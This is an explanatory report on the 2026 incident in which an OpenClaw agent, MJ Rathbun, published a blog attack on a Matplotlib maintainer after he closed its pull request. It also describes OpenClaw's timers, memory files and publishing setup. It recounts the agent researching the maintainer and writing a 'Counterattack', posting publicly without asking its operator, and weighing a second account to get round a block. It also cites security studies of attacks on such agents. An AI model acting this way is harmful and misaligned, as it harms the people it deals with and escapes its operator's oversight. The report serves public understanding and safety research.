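# OpenClaw, Moltbook and the MJ Rathbun Agent

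## The Matplotlib incident and the agent behind it

MJ Rathbun was an AI agent that worked on open-source software in February 2026 through an account on GitHub, a website where programmers store and develop code. On 10 February, the agent submitted a change to Matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer on the project, rejected the change, and within hours an article attacking him by name appeared on the agent's blog. An anonymous person later came forward as the agent's operator and denied having ordered the article or read it before it was published. Shambaugh knew of no earlier case outside a laboratory in which an AI system had attacked someone's reputation to get its way. How much a human directed the agent in this case is still disputed.

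A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, and by itself it produces only text. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files and send messages. The person who sets up and runs an agent is its operator. Open-source projects such as Matplotlib publish their code for anyone to copy and improve. Someone proposes a change to the code by opening a pull request, which GitHub shows together with a discussion thread. A maintainer, who reviews and accepts changes for the project, then merges or closes the pull request. Matplotlib has about 130 million downloads a month, according to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first of four posts Shambaugh wrote about the affair on his blog, The Shamblog.

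### OpenClaw and Moltbook

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published on 24 November 2025. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, passes text to an outside language model such as Anthropic's Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models, and carries out the model's instructions. Users write to it through ordinary messaging apps. It was first called Warelay, then became CLAWDIS on 3 December, Clawdbot on 2 January 2026 and, after trademark complaints from Anthropic, Moltbot on 27 January. Steinberger settled on OpenClaw on 30 January, eleven days before the pull request. The names after Warelay share a lobster theme. The agent's name fits the theme because Mary Jane Rathbun (1860–1943) was an American zoologist who specialized in crustaceans, and its GitHub account was called crabby-rathbun.

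Moltbook is an internet forum for AI agents, which the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January 2026. The operator said the agent had spent some time there early on, and PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* reported that Shambaugh had found a Moltbook account linked to the agent. The quarrel took place on GitHub rather than on Moltbook, through the pull request, the comments and the blog.

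### The pull request

The dispute began with issue #31130 on Matplotlib's GitHub page, where issues describe bugs or possible improvements. Shambaugh opened the issue after noticing that Matplotlib often joined arrays of numbers with np.column_stack, a function from the NumPy library, in places where np.vstack().T would give the same result faster. Given the arrays [1, 2, 3] and [4, 5, 6], np.column_stack makes them the two columns of a table and writes the numbers to memory in the order 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6, alternating between the arrays. np.vstack copies each array whole, as a row, and .T then turns the rows into columns by changing how the program reads the memory, without copying the numbers again.

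In the benchmark, the time fell by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Malik reports in *When AI Fights Back*, an article on the programmers' site DEV Community, that it fell by 24% in a second test, where NumPy first had to expand the arrays to a common shape. Shambaugh came up with the idea and took the measurements. He explained in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – More Things Have Happened* that writing up the issue took him longer than making the change would have. He wrote it up anyway and labeled it "Good first issue", because the project keeps such tasks for people learning to contribute.

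On 10 February crabby-rathbun opened pull request #31132 in response. Blogging as MJ Rathbun, the agent reported in *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026) that its first attempt was a script that replaced all 52 uses of np.column_stack across 20 files, and that the project's automatic tests failed almost immediately. np.column_stack and its replacement are not interchangeable when one array is a plain list of numbers and the other is a table. A smaller version passed. Its exact size is unclear from the agent's posts, since this one gives nine replacements in four files and one from the next day gives three locations in three files. Malik counts nine changed lines in three files, which may explain the figure of nine.

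The same post contains a technical error that no one seems to have pointed out. It includes a rule that the swap also works when both arrays are two-dimensional, but the results differ in that case because np.column_stack places the arrays side by side, while np.vstack().T stacks them vertically and then transposes the result. The error apparently did not affect the pull request, since the tests passed.

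Shambaugh closed the request about 40 minutes after it opened, according to Malik. He noted that the contributor's own website described it as an OpenClaw agent and wrote that "this issue is intended for human contributors". He did not criticize the code. Matplotlib already had a policy requiring a human who understood each new change, and Shambaugh considered the closure routine.

He added later that the maintainers would not have merged the code anyway, because further discussion had persuaded them that the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines. Malik reports that one maintainer, Tim Hoffmann, found a clear advantage only for arrays of more than 3,000 elements. Malik also says the project abandoned the idea before the agent submitted anything, but this is hard to reconcile with the closing comment, which implies that the task was still open for a human to do.

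Press reports give different days for the closure, but time zones could explain the difference. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373*, an entry in a public catalog of harms involving AI, reproduces a passage from The Register that gives the day as Tuesday, 10 February. *WTF*, Mossdorf's article for the German technology site heise, says Wednesday. Malik, who lists the GitHub thread among his sources, writes that the agent replied at 05:23 UTC on 11 February, five hours after the closure. If so, Shambaugh closed the request shortly after midnight UTC, when it was still Tuesday evening in the United States and already Wednesday in Germany.

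### The attack and the apology

The 05:23 comment linked to an article on the agent's blog titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The next day, the software developer Simon Willison copied the comment into his own blog post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026). The comment ended with "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

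The article, which Shambaugh puts at 1,100 words, was mostly about his motives. It mainly claimed that an AI agent's competence had frightened him, that he had wondered what his own value was if a machine could do this work, and that he had closed the request to protect his "little fiefdom". It called this insecurity. It also accused him of hypocrisy because Matplotlib had merged his 25% performance improvement while he rejected the agent's 36% improvement. The 36% figure came from Shambaugh's own issue. The article used personal information about him from elsewhere on the internet to argue that he was "better than this", and Shambaugh says it presented invented details as fact. It treated the rejection as discrimination and left out why the project sets aside easy tasks for beginners.

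*Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a second post published on 11 February, lists the steps under headings that include "Counterattack": look up Shambaugh's history of contributions, write a "scathing" article, publish it, and link to it from the closed pull request. The post reproduces some of the commands, including a search for everything Shambaugh had submitted to Matplotlib. Its lessons include "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back", and its plans include appealing to the other maintainers and documenting future incidents to build a case for "AI contributor rights".

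This is the most detailed account of the method, and the article and the comment did appear where the post says they did. Its timing is unreliable, however. It describes the whole affair, from submission to public battle, as taking two hours, but Malik's times imply nearly six. According to the post, the agent also had to delete its first comment because of a faulty link and post another, so the comment from 05:23 may be the replacement. Both posts are stamped 12:00 am, probably a default of the blog software, so only their dates are useful.

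Shambaugh replied in the pull request thread that speed was one of several considerations, along with the burden of review and the health of the community, and that closing the request followed the project's policy. He offered the agent grace and asked for the same in return. He also wrote that he could not tell how much human oversight the article had received.

Later on 11 February the agent posted an apology in another blog entry, "Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned". Malik reports that the agent conceded it had "crossed a line" and promised to read a project's policies before contributing. But the attack stayed online. By 12 February the thread had grown to 45 comments, some from amused programmers trying to give the agent new instructions, and the maintainer Thomas Caswell restricted the thread to project collaborators.

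### From Shambaugh's account to the end of the activity

Shambaugh published his first account at 16:22 UTC on 12 February, about 35 hours after the agent's comment. He said the agent had tried to bully its way into widely used software by attacking the reputation of the person guarding it. He thought it more likely than not that no human had told the agent to do this, and he asked its owner to contact him, anonymously if they preferred.

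The technology site Ars Technica then ran a story containing quotations that Shambaugh had never written or spoken. It later retracted the story and admitted that AI had produced the quotations. Shambaugh estimated, without counting, that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. This suggests that the agent's article persuaded some of its readers.

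The agent meanwhile kept submitting code to other projects and blogging about it. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – Forensics and More Fallout*, Shambaugh compiled GitHub activity data showing that the account worked day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published its attack on him eight hours in.

The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack, around 17 February. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward* quotes the operator's statement at length. The operator called the project "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software, and said that supervision had consisted of replies of five to ten words. After hearing about the bad reaction to the attack, the operator had told the agent only that "you should act more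 professional". The operator also offered an apology of sorts, which The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* quotes as beginning "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you".

Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to leave the account in place as a public record. His post about the operator is undated, but he had linked to it from his first post by 20 February. In it, he noted that crabby-rathbun was no longer active on GitHub as of the day before.

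### Records, testimony and inference

The public records of the incident are the GitHub threads, the account's activity history, and the agent's blog. They establish that the account proposed a change, that Shambaugh closed it, and that the account then published an attack on him and linked to it. They cannot show whether a person typed an instruction beforehand, because conversations between an operator and an OpenClaw agent do not appear on GitHub. A language model wrote the blog posts, and the numbers of files and hours they give are unreliable.

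Most of what anyone knows about the setup behind the account comes from the operator, including the purpose of the project, the use of several models from different companies, the short messages, and the early time on Moltbook. The operator also supplied the soul document, the text file that set out the agent's character. Nobody has confirmed the operator's identity. Shambaugh is inclined to believe much of the operator's statement, but warns that the operator may have made it up and that someone in that position has reason to play down their own part.

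Every explanation of why the article was written is an inference from those materials. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote it without the operator instructing, reviewing or approving it. Willison thought it looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do on its own, but added that an operator could easily prompt an agent to behave this way while staying in full control. Malik asserts near the start of his article that no human told the agent to do it, but later quotes Willison's caution and calls the question unresolved.

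## How OpenClaw lets a language model act without being prompted

A language model runs only when a program sends it text. In an ordinary chatbot, that program waits for a person to type something. OpenClaw also accepts typed messages, but it can send text to the model on a timer, carry out the commands the model returns, and keep notes from one run to the next. Acting "without being prompted" therefore means acting on a prompt supplied by OpenClaw, without a new message from a person.

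*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) lists three ways OpenClaw differs from a conventional chatbot: it uses tools and skills, keeps memory between conversations, and has access to the computer's files, command line, browser and applications. Coding assistants already have much of this. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, edits files and runs commands, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a loop much like OpenClaw's. In ordinary use, though, Claude Code stops at the end of the task a programmer gives it, while OpenClaw keeps running between tasks and its timers can start new ones. Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, read the source code as it stood on 5 March and identified the timer as the feature that departs from the usual pattern of question and answer.

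OpenClaw's documentation from January and early February 2026 describes these mechanisms in detail, though some of it uses the project's earlier names, Clawdbot and Moltbot. The documentation covers the default settings, many of which MJ Rathbun's operator could have changed.

### The parts of the program

OpenClaw's central component is the Gateway, a program that starts once and keeps running in the background. One Gateway serves a whole computer. According to *Gateway architecture* (2026), a documentation page last updated on 22 January, the Gateway handles every messaging channel, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal and iMessage.

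*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides the software into four layers. The access layer receives messages and converts them to a common format. The routing layer matches each message to an agent and a session, which is one continuing conversation with its history. The business layer assembles the prompt, calls the model and runs the tools. The storage layer saves settings, conversations and logs on the computer.

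The Gateway contains no language model. It can use an outside company's model or one that runs on the same machine. Moltbot's *Heartbeat (Gateway)*, a page from late January, includes a setting that gives timed runs a different model from ordinary chats, and individual scheduled jobs can also have their own models. MJ Rathbun's operator claimed to have used models from several companies, which these settings would have made easy.

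Both the language model and the program running it affect what an agent will do. Wang and colleagues ran 205 test cases in 13 categories of attack on OpenClaw and five related products. With GPT-5.4-Mini, OpenClaw completed none of the data-theft cases. With Kimi-K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it completed 20%. Kimi-K2.5 succeeded in 8.33% of attempts to spread from one machine to others when it ran in OpenClaw, but in 66.67% when it ran in KimiClaw, Moonshot's cloud service based on OpenClaw. These percentages come from small samples, with an average of about 16 cases per category. The tests also used attack scenarios, so they do not measure how often an agent does harm that nobody asked for.

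A tool is an action that the model can request by name, such as reading a file, opening a web page or running a command. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), which covers the February code, describes OpenClaw's default agent, pi, as able to do coding tasks and run executable programs. The broadest tool is the shell, the computer's text command line, because it can run nearly every other program on the machine. An agent with a shell can work on GitHub through GitHub's own command-line program if someone has installed it and logged in. OpenClaw can confine the tools to a sandbox, but Ge found that this option was off by default.

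A skill is a folder whose main file, SKILL.md, explains in ordinary language how to do a task or use a service. The model reads the explanation and then uses the tools it already has. Users can write their own skills or download them from ClawHub, a public registry. Each skill declares which permissions it needs, but Ge found no check that its behavior matches the declaration.

Agents can also add to their own abilities. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page by Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, reports that the lab's agents needed email, so they installed software to connect to Proton Mail, configured it and recorded the steps for later use, all without being told how. The introduction for one agent, Mira, says it emailed everyone in the lab before anyone told it to stop. That may be the agent's own account, since the introductions come from either the agents or their human collaborators.

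### Memory in text files

The model retains nothing between calls. According to Clawdbot's *Memory*, it "remembers" only what the agent has written to disk. OpenClaw gives each agent a folder, called the workspace, where plain text files hold the agent's instructions and notes.

| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating rules, including how to use the memory files |
| SOUL.md | Character, tone and limits |
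| USER.md | Information about the person the agent works for |
| TOOLS.md | Local notes about tools, such as device names |
| HEARTBEAT.md | A checklist for timed runs |
| MEMORY.md | Selected long-term notes |
| memory/ followed by a date | A log of one day's events |

Accounts differ on how these files reach the model. Bau Lab says in one place that OpenClaw puts SOUL.md into the prompt automatically, and in another that the agent opens it as its first action. According to Ge's reading of the code, OpenClaw adds the text to the system prompt at every model call, which supports the first account. Both may happen, because the default AGENTS.md also contains an instruction to read SOUL.md at the start of each session.

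Memory caused similar confusion. According to a correction to Moltbot's documentation, MEMORY.md, if it exists, takes up space in the prompt on every turn, while the daily logs enter only when the agent opens them. Under the default instructions, the agent should open today's and yesterday's logs.

The agent can edit these files, so its rules can change without a person editing them. Moltbot's *AGENTS.md* (2026), the default version from 24 January, instructs the agent to record its mistakes and to update AGENTS.md, TOOLS.md or the relevant skill when it learns a lesson. MJ Rathbun's second blog post on the dispute ended with lessons such as "Fight back". If the agent was following the default instructions, it may have saved such lessons in its files, where they would have influenced later runs, but the public records do not show whether it did.

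### One cycle of the loop

A cycle starts when a chat message, timer or scheduled job reaches the Gateway. Clawdbot's *Agent Loop* (2026), dated 19 January, describes what follows as a single run in a fixed order. The Gateway first finds the right session. Only one run at a time can happen in a session, so a new one waits for the current one to end. The Gateway then builds the prompt from OpenClaw's base text, the skills, the workspace files, the conversation so far and the tools the agent may use.

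freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains that the model responds with either ordinary text, which ends the run, or a tool call. A tool call is structured output that names a tool and gives its inputs, such as the shell and a command to run in it. OpenClaw performs the requested action, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The model can then request another tool based on the result.

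This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool, or until an error, a time limit or a person stops the run. OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, a later version of the same documentation, gives a default time limit of 48 hours, though the limit in February may have been different.

The repetition lets an agent respond to its own failures. When MJ Rathbun's first version of the Matplotlib change failed its tests, a tool call returned the error messages, and the model used them to produce its next outputs. No person had to report the failure or ask for a second attempt.

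At the end, OpenClaw saves the conversation automatically, but notes in the workspace usually exist only if the model wrote them with a tool call. When a conversation grows too long for the model, OpenClaw condenses it into a summary. Clawdbot's memory documentation describes an automatic step that saves notes to disk before this happens.

### The heartbeat

The heartbeat is a timer in the Gateway that sends the agent a fixed message, by default every 30 minutes. The message arrives in the agent's main session, which also contains the user's direct chats. In late January, the default message instructed the agent to read HEARTBEAT.md, follow it strictly and leave old tasks from earlier chats alone. If nothing needed attention, the agent was to reply HEARTBEAT_OK, which OpenClaw discarded without showing it to the user. OpenClaw sent any other reply to the chat channel the user had last used.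 The user received only the final text, without the tool calls that led to it.

Clawdbot's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* gives an earlier, looser default message, with instructions to "consider outstanding tasks" and to check on the agent's human now and then during the day. The late-January page still explains these phrases, although the new default message omits them.

How much an agent does on a heartbeat depends largely on its files. If HEARTBEAT.md contains only headings and blank lines, OpenClaw skips the run to save the cost of calling the model. If the file is missing, the run goes ahead and the model decides what to do. The default AGENTS.md discourages the agent from answering HEARTBEAT_OK every time and lists work that needs no permission, such as checking on projects, updating documentation, and committing its own changes and pushing them to a shared copy of the code, often on GitHub.

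The same file requires the agent to ask before sending emails, tweets or public posts, or doing "anything that leaves the machine". These rules conflict for an agent that works on public code, since a push also leaves the machine. An article about a maintainer is plainly a public post, so under the default rules the agent should have asked first. But the operator may have replaced those rules, and they are only text in a prompt, which the agent may not follow. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, a later version, lets the agent freely send messages and posts that the user has asked for.

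Over the 59 hours that the MJ Rathbun account was active, a 30-minute timer would fire 118 times. For users who connected Claude by logging in to an Anthropic account, the default interval was one hour, which gives 59. The operator has not disclosed the agent's real intervals. OpenClaw also postpones a heartbeat when the main session is busy, and scheduled jobs and chat messages start additional runs. Even so, an agent on the default settings can be active around the clock without a person staying awake.

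Because heartbeats share the main session, material that the agent reads during a timed run can affect what it does later. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which agents read ordinary misinformation of the kind found on social platforms, with no hidden commands. Some of it entered their memory and influenced their behavior in later sessions. The experiments did not use the live Moltbook site, and they tested a version of OpenClaw that predates an update removing HEARTBEAT_OK exchanges from the saved conversation.

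### Cron jobs and self-made reminders

A cron job, named after the Unix scheduler, runs a task on a schedule. Clawdbot's *Cron jobs (Gateway scheduler)* describes three kinds of schedule: once at a given time, repeatedly at a fixed interval, or on a calendar pattern such as seven o'clock every morning. The Gateway keeps the jobs in a file, so they survive a restart, but they run only while the Gateway is running.

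A cron job can run in the main session or in its own isolated session. In the main session, the job's text either waits for the next heartbeat or triggers one immediately, and the agent handles it with the recent conversation in context. By version 2026.2.5, according to that version's documentation, *Cron jobs (Gateway scheduler)*, each isolated run started with no earlier conversation and sent a summary to a chat channel by default. In the January version, the output stayed internal unless the job specified delivery. OpenClaw currently recommends cron for exact timing or isolation, and the heartbeat when approximate timing is fine and the agent needs the session's context.

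The agent can also use the scheduler as a tool to add, change, remove or immediately run jobs. The default AGENTS.md also permits it to edit HEARTBEAT.md. An agent can therefore assign itself work, and when a cron job it created comes due, the run starts with text the model wrote earlier.

According to its operator, MJ Rathbun was told to create and manage reminders for almost everything. If that is true, a human gave one general instruction and the model wrote many of the specific ones. It is then hard to say whether a given act was prompted, because the person wanted the agent to check on its work regularly but may never have seen the wording of a particular check or known when it would run.

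Later releases keep both mechanisms, with changes to names and settings. Cron jobs are now called automations, although the old command remains as an alternative (OpenClaw, *Automations*). Messages from timed runs no longer go to anyone by default, so users have to turn on the reports that the January version sent automatically (OpenClaw, *Heartbeat*).

### A reconstructed check of a pull request

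The following example is a reconstruction from the documentation, and it shows what the software allows rather than what MJ Rathbun did. Suppose that an agent has opened a pull request and creates a reminder with this tool call:

```json
{
  "name": "Check pull requests",
  "schedule": { "kind": "every", "everyMs": 3600000 },
  "sessionTarget": "isolated",
  "payload": {
    "kind": "agentTurn",
    "message": "Look for new comments on my pull requests and deal with them."
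  }
}
```

The interval, given in milliseconds, is one hour. After an hour, the Gateway opens a new session and sends the model the reminder's message and the agent's standing instructions. The model first outputs a tool call for a command that prints the comments on the pull request, using GitHub's command-line program. OpenClaw runs the command and returns the thread, in which a maintainer has asked why the new code is faster.

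On the second call, the model requests a command that posts an answer. OpenClaw runs it and returns GitHub's confirmation. On the third call, the model records in the day's log that it has answered the question, so that later runs can look this up. On the fourth, it writes a short plain-text summary, which ends the run and goes to the user's chat. The run takes four model calls and no human message, and the job runs again in an hour.

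If the maintainer has instead closed the pull request, the same loop could produce a polite reply or nothing at all. It could also lead the model to look up the maintainer's other work, write a new file in a blog's folder, and run the commands that publish it. OpenClaw handles a reply to a maintainer and an article about one in the same way, as tool calls with text as input. Which of these the model does depends on its training and on the prompt, including the soul document, the reminder, any notes from earlier runs and the maintainer's comment.

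The steps that MJ Rathbun listed on its blog fit this pattern, but the timing fits less well. Roughly five hours passed between the closure and the comment, enough for ten heartbeats at the default half-hour interval. An agent that checked the thread at every heartbeat and responded at once would probably have commented sooner. MJ Rathbun may have been on a slower schedule or working on other projects, or a person may have started the run.

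The operator's computer would hold better evidence of what started a run than GitHub would. OpenClaw marks the prompt of each isolated job with the job's name and number. It also keeps a history of the job's runs, but automatically deletes old entries. These records would not be conclusive, since Ge found that OpenClaw keeps its logs in an ordinary folder where an agent could overwrite or delete them.

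## How the agent held accounts and published a blog

An agent needs an account to comment on GitHub. A program uses an account through an access token, a secret string it sends with each request. GitHub checks the token and treats the request as the account holder's, whether a person, a script or a language model produced it.

GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* describes these tokens as an alternative to passwords for using the site from the command line or through other programs. A token has all of its owner's permissions unless the owner limits it to certain ones, called scopes. GitHub advises users to protect tokens like passwords and recommends GitHub Apps instead for long-lived integrations.

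The scopes can be broad. Suominen's *GitHub Tokens for GitHub CLI* lists three that a classic token needs to use every feature of GitHub's command-line tool: repo, read:org and gist. The repo scope covers code, issues and pull requests, so a token that lets an agent submit a bug fix also lets it reply to the reviewer. Classic tokens don't have to expire. The operator has not disclosed which kind of token MJ Rathbun used.

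A token determines what an agent can do, but GitHub's rules determine whether the account is allowed. Whether a person authorized a particular comment or article depends on what they told the agent. An agent can hold a valid token for an account that breaks the rules, and it can use a permitted account to publish something nobody asked for.

### The known accounts

Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)*, last updated on 13 February, dates the crabby-rathbun account to 31 January 2026, ten days before the pull request. The entry is a secondary compilation and contains some errors. For example, it says the attack on Shambaugh had been taken down or renamed, but Shambaugh reported that it stayed up after the apology. The entry counts 28 repositories (project folders) on the account. Of these, 26 were forks (copies of other people's projects), mostly from computational chemistry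 and scientific Python. Rathbun's profile page also shows a fork of OpenClaw itself.

The blog belonged to the same GitHub account. The evidence that the agent had an account on X, formerly Twitter, is weaker. Longterm Wiki gives the handle @CrabbyRathbun, and The Shamblog includes "CrabbyRathbun" in a list of the agent's names without connecting it to a particular site. Moltbook required an X account to join, so one probably existed. But Longterm Wiki also quotes a statement on the agent's own website that the agent had no public social media profiles.

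It is not known who registered these accounts. The operator told Shambaugh that the agent ran with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data away from it, but did not explain in the published statement who set them up. The agent's comments do not answer the question either. In one, it referred to a human operator who managed its configuration. In another, which The Shamblog quotes and calls confused, it wrote that it had been "deployed by MJ (crabby-rathbun)", which is the agent's own name.

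In *Afternoon Ops* (Rathbun, 2026), a blog post dated 11 February, the agent reported trying to open an account on GitLab, another site for hosting code. To finish, it needed a username, an email verification and a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated sign-ups. It also lacked a connection to a web browser. If GitHub's registration page had similar requirements in January, a person probably completed at least some of them. But the agent planned to finish the GitLab registration itself once it had the browser, so it may have done the same on GitHub.

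The operator could use the account too. Shambaugh had asked anyone claiming to run the agent to prove it by posting a unique key from one of its accounts, and he later noted that the operator had shown they could upload to the blog. This is good evidence that the person controlled the account, but it doesn't identify them. It also means that posts by a human and by the agent can appear on GitHub under the same name.

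### The command-line tool

The agent worked on GitHub through gh, GitHub's official command-line program. The operator reported telling it to create scheduled tasks that used gh for the jobs explained in the table below. The commands shown are typical for each job, and two of them belong to git, the separate program that records versions of code.

| Job | What it does | Typical command |
|---|---|---|
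| Check mentions | Lists places where someone has addressed the account | `gh api notifications` |
| Discover repositories | Searches for projects to work on | `gh search repos` |
| Fork | Copies a project into the agent's account | `gh repo fork` |
| Branch | Starts a separate line of changes | `git switch -c` |
| Commit | Saves a set of changes with a description | `git commit` |
| Open a pull request | Asks a project to accept the changes | `gh pr create` |
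| Respond | Adds a comment to a discussion | `gh issue comment` |

Willison observed in August 2025 that a coding agent with a command line and access to GitHub's gh tool can use all of the tool's functions with almost no extra instruction, because every leading language model can already use it.

Only a maintainer could merge the agent's changes into Matplotlib, so none of these commands let it change the project's code on its own. But on most public projects, any account can leave a comment, and it appears immediately.

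The agent's access also depended on staying logged in to gh. *Afternoon Ops* reported that the agent was no longer logged in, so it could not fork projects or open pull requests until someone or something ran the login command again. By the following afternoon, *Morning Later* (Rathbun, 2026) reported completed pull requests to two more projects. Logging in to gh normally involves approving the request in a browser, so the operator may have stepped in during the night or morning after the attack. But the command also accepts a stored token, which the agent could have supplied. The agent may also have misread the error, since it had trouble even finding gh on its computer on the day of the attack.

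### A website made from a repository

The agent described setting up its website on 8 February in *Building My Digital Home* (Rathbun, 2026). It used Quarto, which *Rebuilding My Data Science Blog* (Deignan, 2026) describes as a static site generator. Such a program turns text files into web pages in advance, so the host only has to deliver them. GitHub Pages, a free service, hosted the site.

To publish an article, the agent wrote a text file, committed it to the site's repository and sent it to GitHub with the command `git push`. The push started a script on GitHub's computers, run through the service GitHub Actions, that rebuilt the site and put it online. The agent wrote in *Website Beautification and Lectures Section Launch* (Rathbun, 2026) that this took about five minutes.

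The site had no drafts, no editor and no second login, so anyone with permission to save a file to the main branch, the official version of the repository, could publish it to the world. At Matplotlib, by contrast, the agent's changes had no effect until somebody else accepted them. The operator could have required similar approval on the website, since GitHub lets owners make changes to the main branch wait for a second account's approval. But automatic publishing is ordinary for a personal site, and it is harmless enough when the person pushing the files is also responsible for them.

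Mistakes also went through unchecked. According to Rathbun's log of the dispute, the agent was unsure where Quarto kept its posts, so it put the article about Shambaugh in two folders, one of which followed a different program's conventions. The log is incomplete. The one command it gives for adding files would have picked up only the copy in the wrong folder, yet the article appeared at an address matching the right one.

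By the wiki's count, the site had 26 posts from 8 to 12 February, or about five a day. According to the statement in The Shamblog, the agent had instructions to blog frequently about its work, reflect on improvements and document its "engagement on GitHub", so that the operator could follow its progress there instead of receiving messages.

*Morning Later* lists completed tasks and obstacles, and mentions checks on open pull requests every 30 minutes. In it, the agent also addresses the operator directly, writing that a maintainer of the physics package AiiDA had offered "to add you as co-author" and that SymPy, an algebra library, needed "your preferred name/email" for its list of contributors. Under "Next steps", the agent was waiting for "your decision" on a warning that a maintainer of PySCF, a chemistry package, had posted about the account.

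Under this arrangement, the operator could usually read a report only after it was public. It also made publishing a routine part of the job. OpenClaw's default instructions required an agent to ask before making public posts, but an agent told to blog frequently would find it hard to ask each time. A rejected pull request was clearly "engagement on GitHub", so an article about the rejection fell within the subject the operator had assigned. As the operator described it, the assignment did not call for an attack on the maintainer. If that account is true, the operator had authorized the blog and the general topic, but nobody had authorized this article.

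### The research on Shambaugh

Most of the raw material for the article came from GitHub. The agent's log includes three research commands:

```bash
gh api users/scottshambaugh
gh search issues --repo matplotlib/matplotlib \
  --author scottshambaugh --include-prs
gh pr view 31132 --repo matplotlib/matplotlib \
  --json title,body,comments,state,mergedBy,author
```

The first retrieves Shambaugh's public profile. The second lists the issues and pull requests he had opened at Matplotlib, and the third retrieves the agent's own pull request with its comments, including his reason for closing it. The agent based its charge of hypocrisy on at least seven merged pull requests from the list that made Matplotlib faster.

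Open-source projects keep these histories public so that anyone can see who changed what and why. The agent's token gave it no access to private information about Shambaugh, and a person with a browser could have found the same pull requests in a few minutes.

Longterm Wiki reports that the article also mentioned Shambaugh's blog and two hobby projects, one on topographic mapping and the other a set of computer models of the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek astronomical device. The log has no command for finding this personal material. OpenClaw agents can search the web, but the first command may also have led the agent to Shambaugh's website, because GitHub profiles have a field for one.

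The agent had little else to find. Shambaugh says in The Shamblog that he had long been careful about what he posted under his real name and had removed his details from data brokers, companies that sell personal information. The same search on someone less careful could have found more damaging material.

### GitHub's rules

GitHub allows automated accounts but not automated sign-ups. Its Terms of Service, in the version effective from 27 April 2026, state that "You must be a human to create an Account". They permit machine accounts, which an individual human sets up to perform only automated tasks. That person accepts the terms on the account's behalf, supplies a valid email address and is responsible for the account's actions. Several people may direct a machine account, but its owner remains "ultimately responsible". One person may have one free machine account in addition to a free personal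 account.

This version took effect more than two months after the incident. The account rules were probably the same in February, since ConductAtlas' *GitHub Terms of Service*, which tracks changes to the document, describes the April revision as adding a section on AI features and the use of data to train models. ConductAtlas classes a July 2026 change as formatting only.

Under these terms, crabby-rathbun looks like a machine account, and its use of a language model does not disqualify it. Whether it was valid depends on who registered it. If the operator registered it and accepted the terms, the account met the main condition. If the agent completed the registration alone, the account broke the rules from the start. The operator's later use of the blog for a personal statement also fits poorly with the limit to automated tasks, though this is a minor matter.

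GitHub's rules allowed the operator to stay anonymous, because a real name is optional for an ordinary free account. The account rules also don't require a machine account to identify itself publicly as one. The Rathbun profile page called its owner a "Scientific Coder & Crustacean Enthusiast" and did not mention AI, apart from the fork of OpenClaw. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent as operating under "a constructed human identity". That fits the name and the profile, but the agent's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent, which is how Shambaugh knew. When someone asked on GitHub whether it was human, it answered that it was an AI assistant.

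The terms are clearest about who is responsible for what an account publishes. Users are responsible for all content and activity under their accounts, and for "any harm resulting" from their content. A user includes anyone who "directs the use of the Account", and the website's files were content on GitHub. Under these terms, the operator was responsible for the article about Shambaugh even if the agent wrote and published it unasked.

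After the PySCF maintainer suggested blocking the agent, it asked in *Morning Later* whether it should close its pull request and reopen it "from a different account". The post concerns only PySCF, although Longterm Wiki presents this as a tactic from the Matplotlib dispute. Using a second free machine account would have broken GitHub's limit on free accounts, but using the operator's personal account, if there was one, would not have. The agent left the choice to the operator, whose answer is not public.

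## What the agent's instructions said

The most discussed part of MJ Rathbun's instructions is the soul document, SOUL.md, which the operator published in a statement around 17 February. The operator also used the statement to describe the agent's task, which is not in SOUL.md.

### How SOUL.md works

OpenClaw copies SOUL.md into the system prompt along with AGENTS.md, which holds the operating rules. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of OpenClaw agents, calls AGENTS.md the main file governing what the agent does. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends using SOUL.md for "voice, stance, and style" and advises against turning it into "a security policy dump". By default, OpenClaw cuts off any workspace file after 20,000 characters. MJ Rathbun's soul document has fewer than 300 words, so the model would have received all of it.

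OpenClaw does not check whether the agent follows SOUL.md. A rule in the file to ask before posting in public works only if the model reads it and then writes a question instead of a command. In the documentation for CoderClaw, a program derived from OpenClaw, *System Prompt* describes safety rules in the system prompt as "advisory". For hard limits, the February version of OpenClaw's *system prompt* page refers operators to settings such as tool restrictions, execution approvals and sandboxing. These settings apply whatever the model writes, but operators can switch them off.

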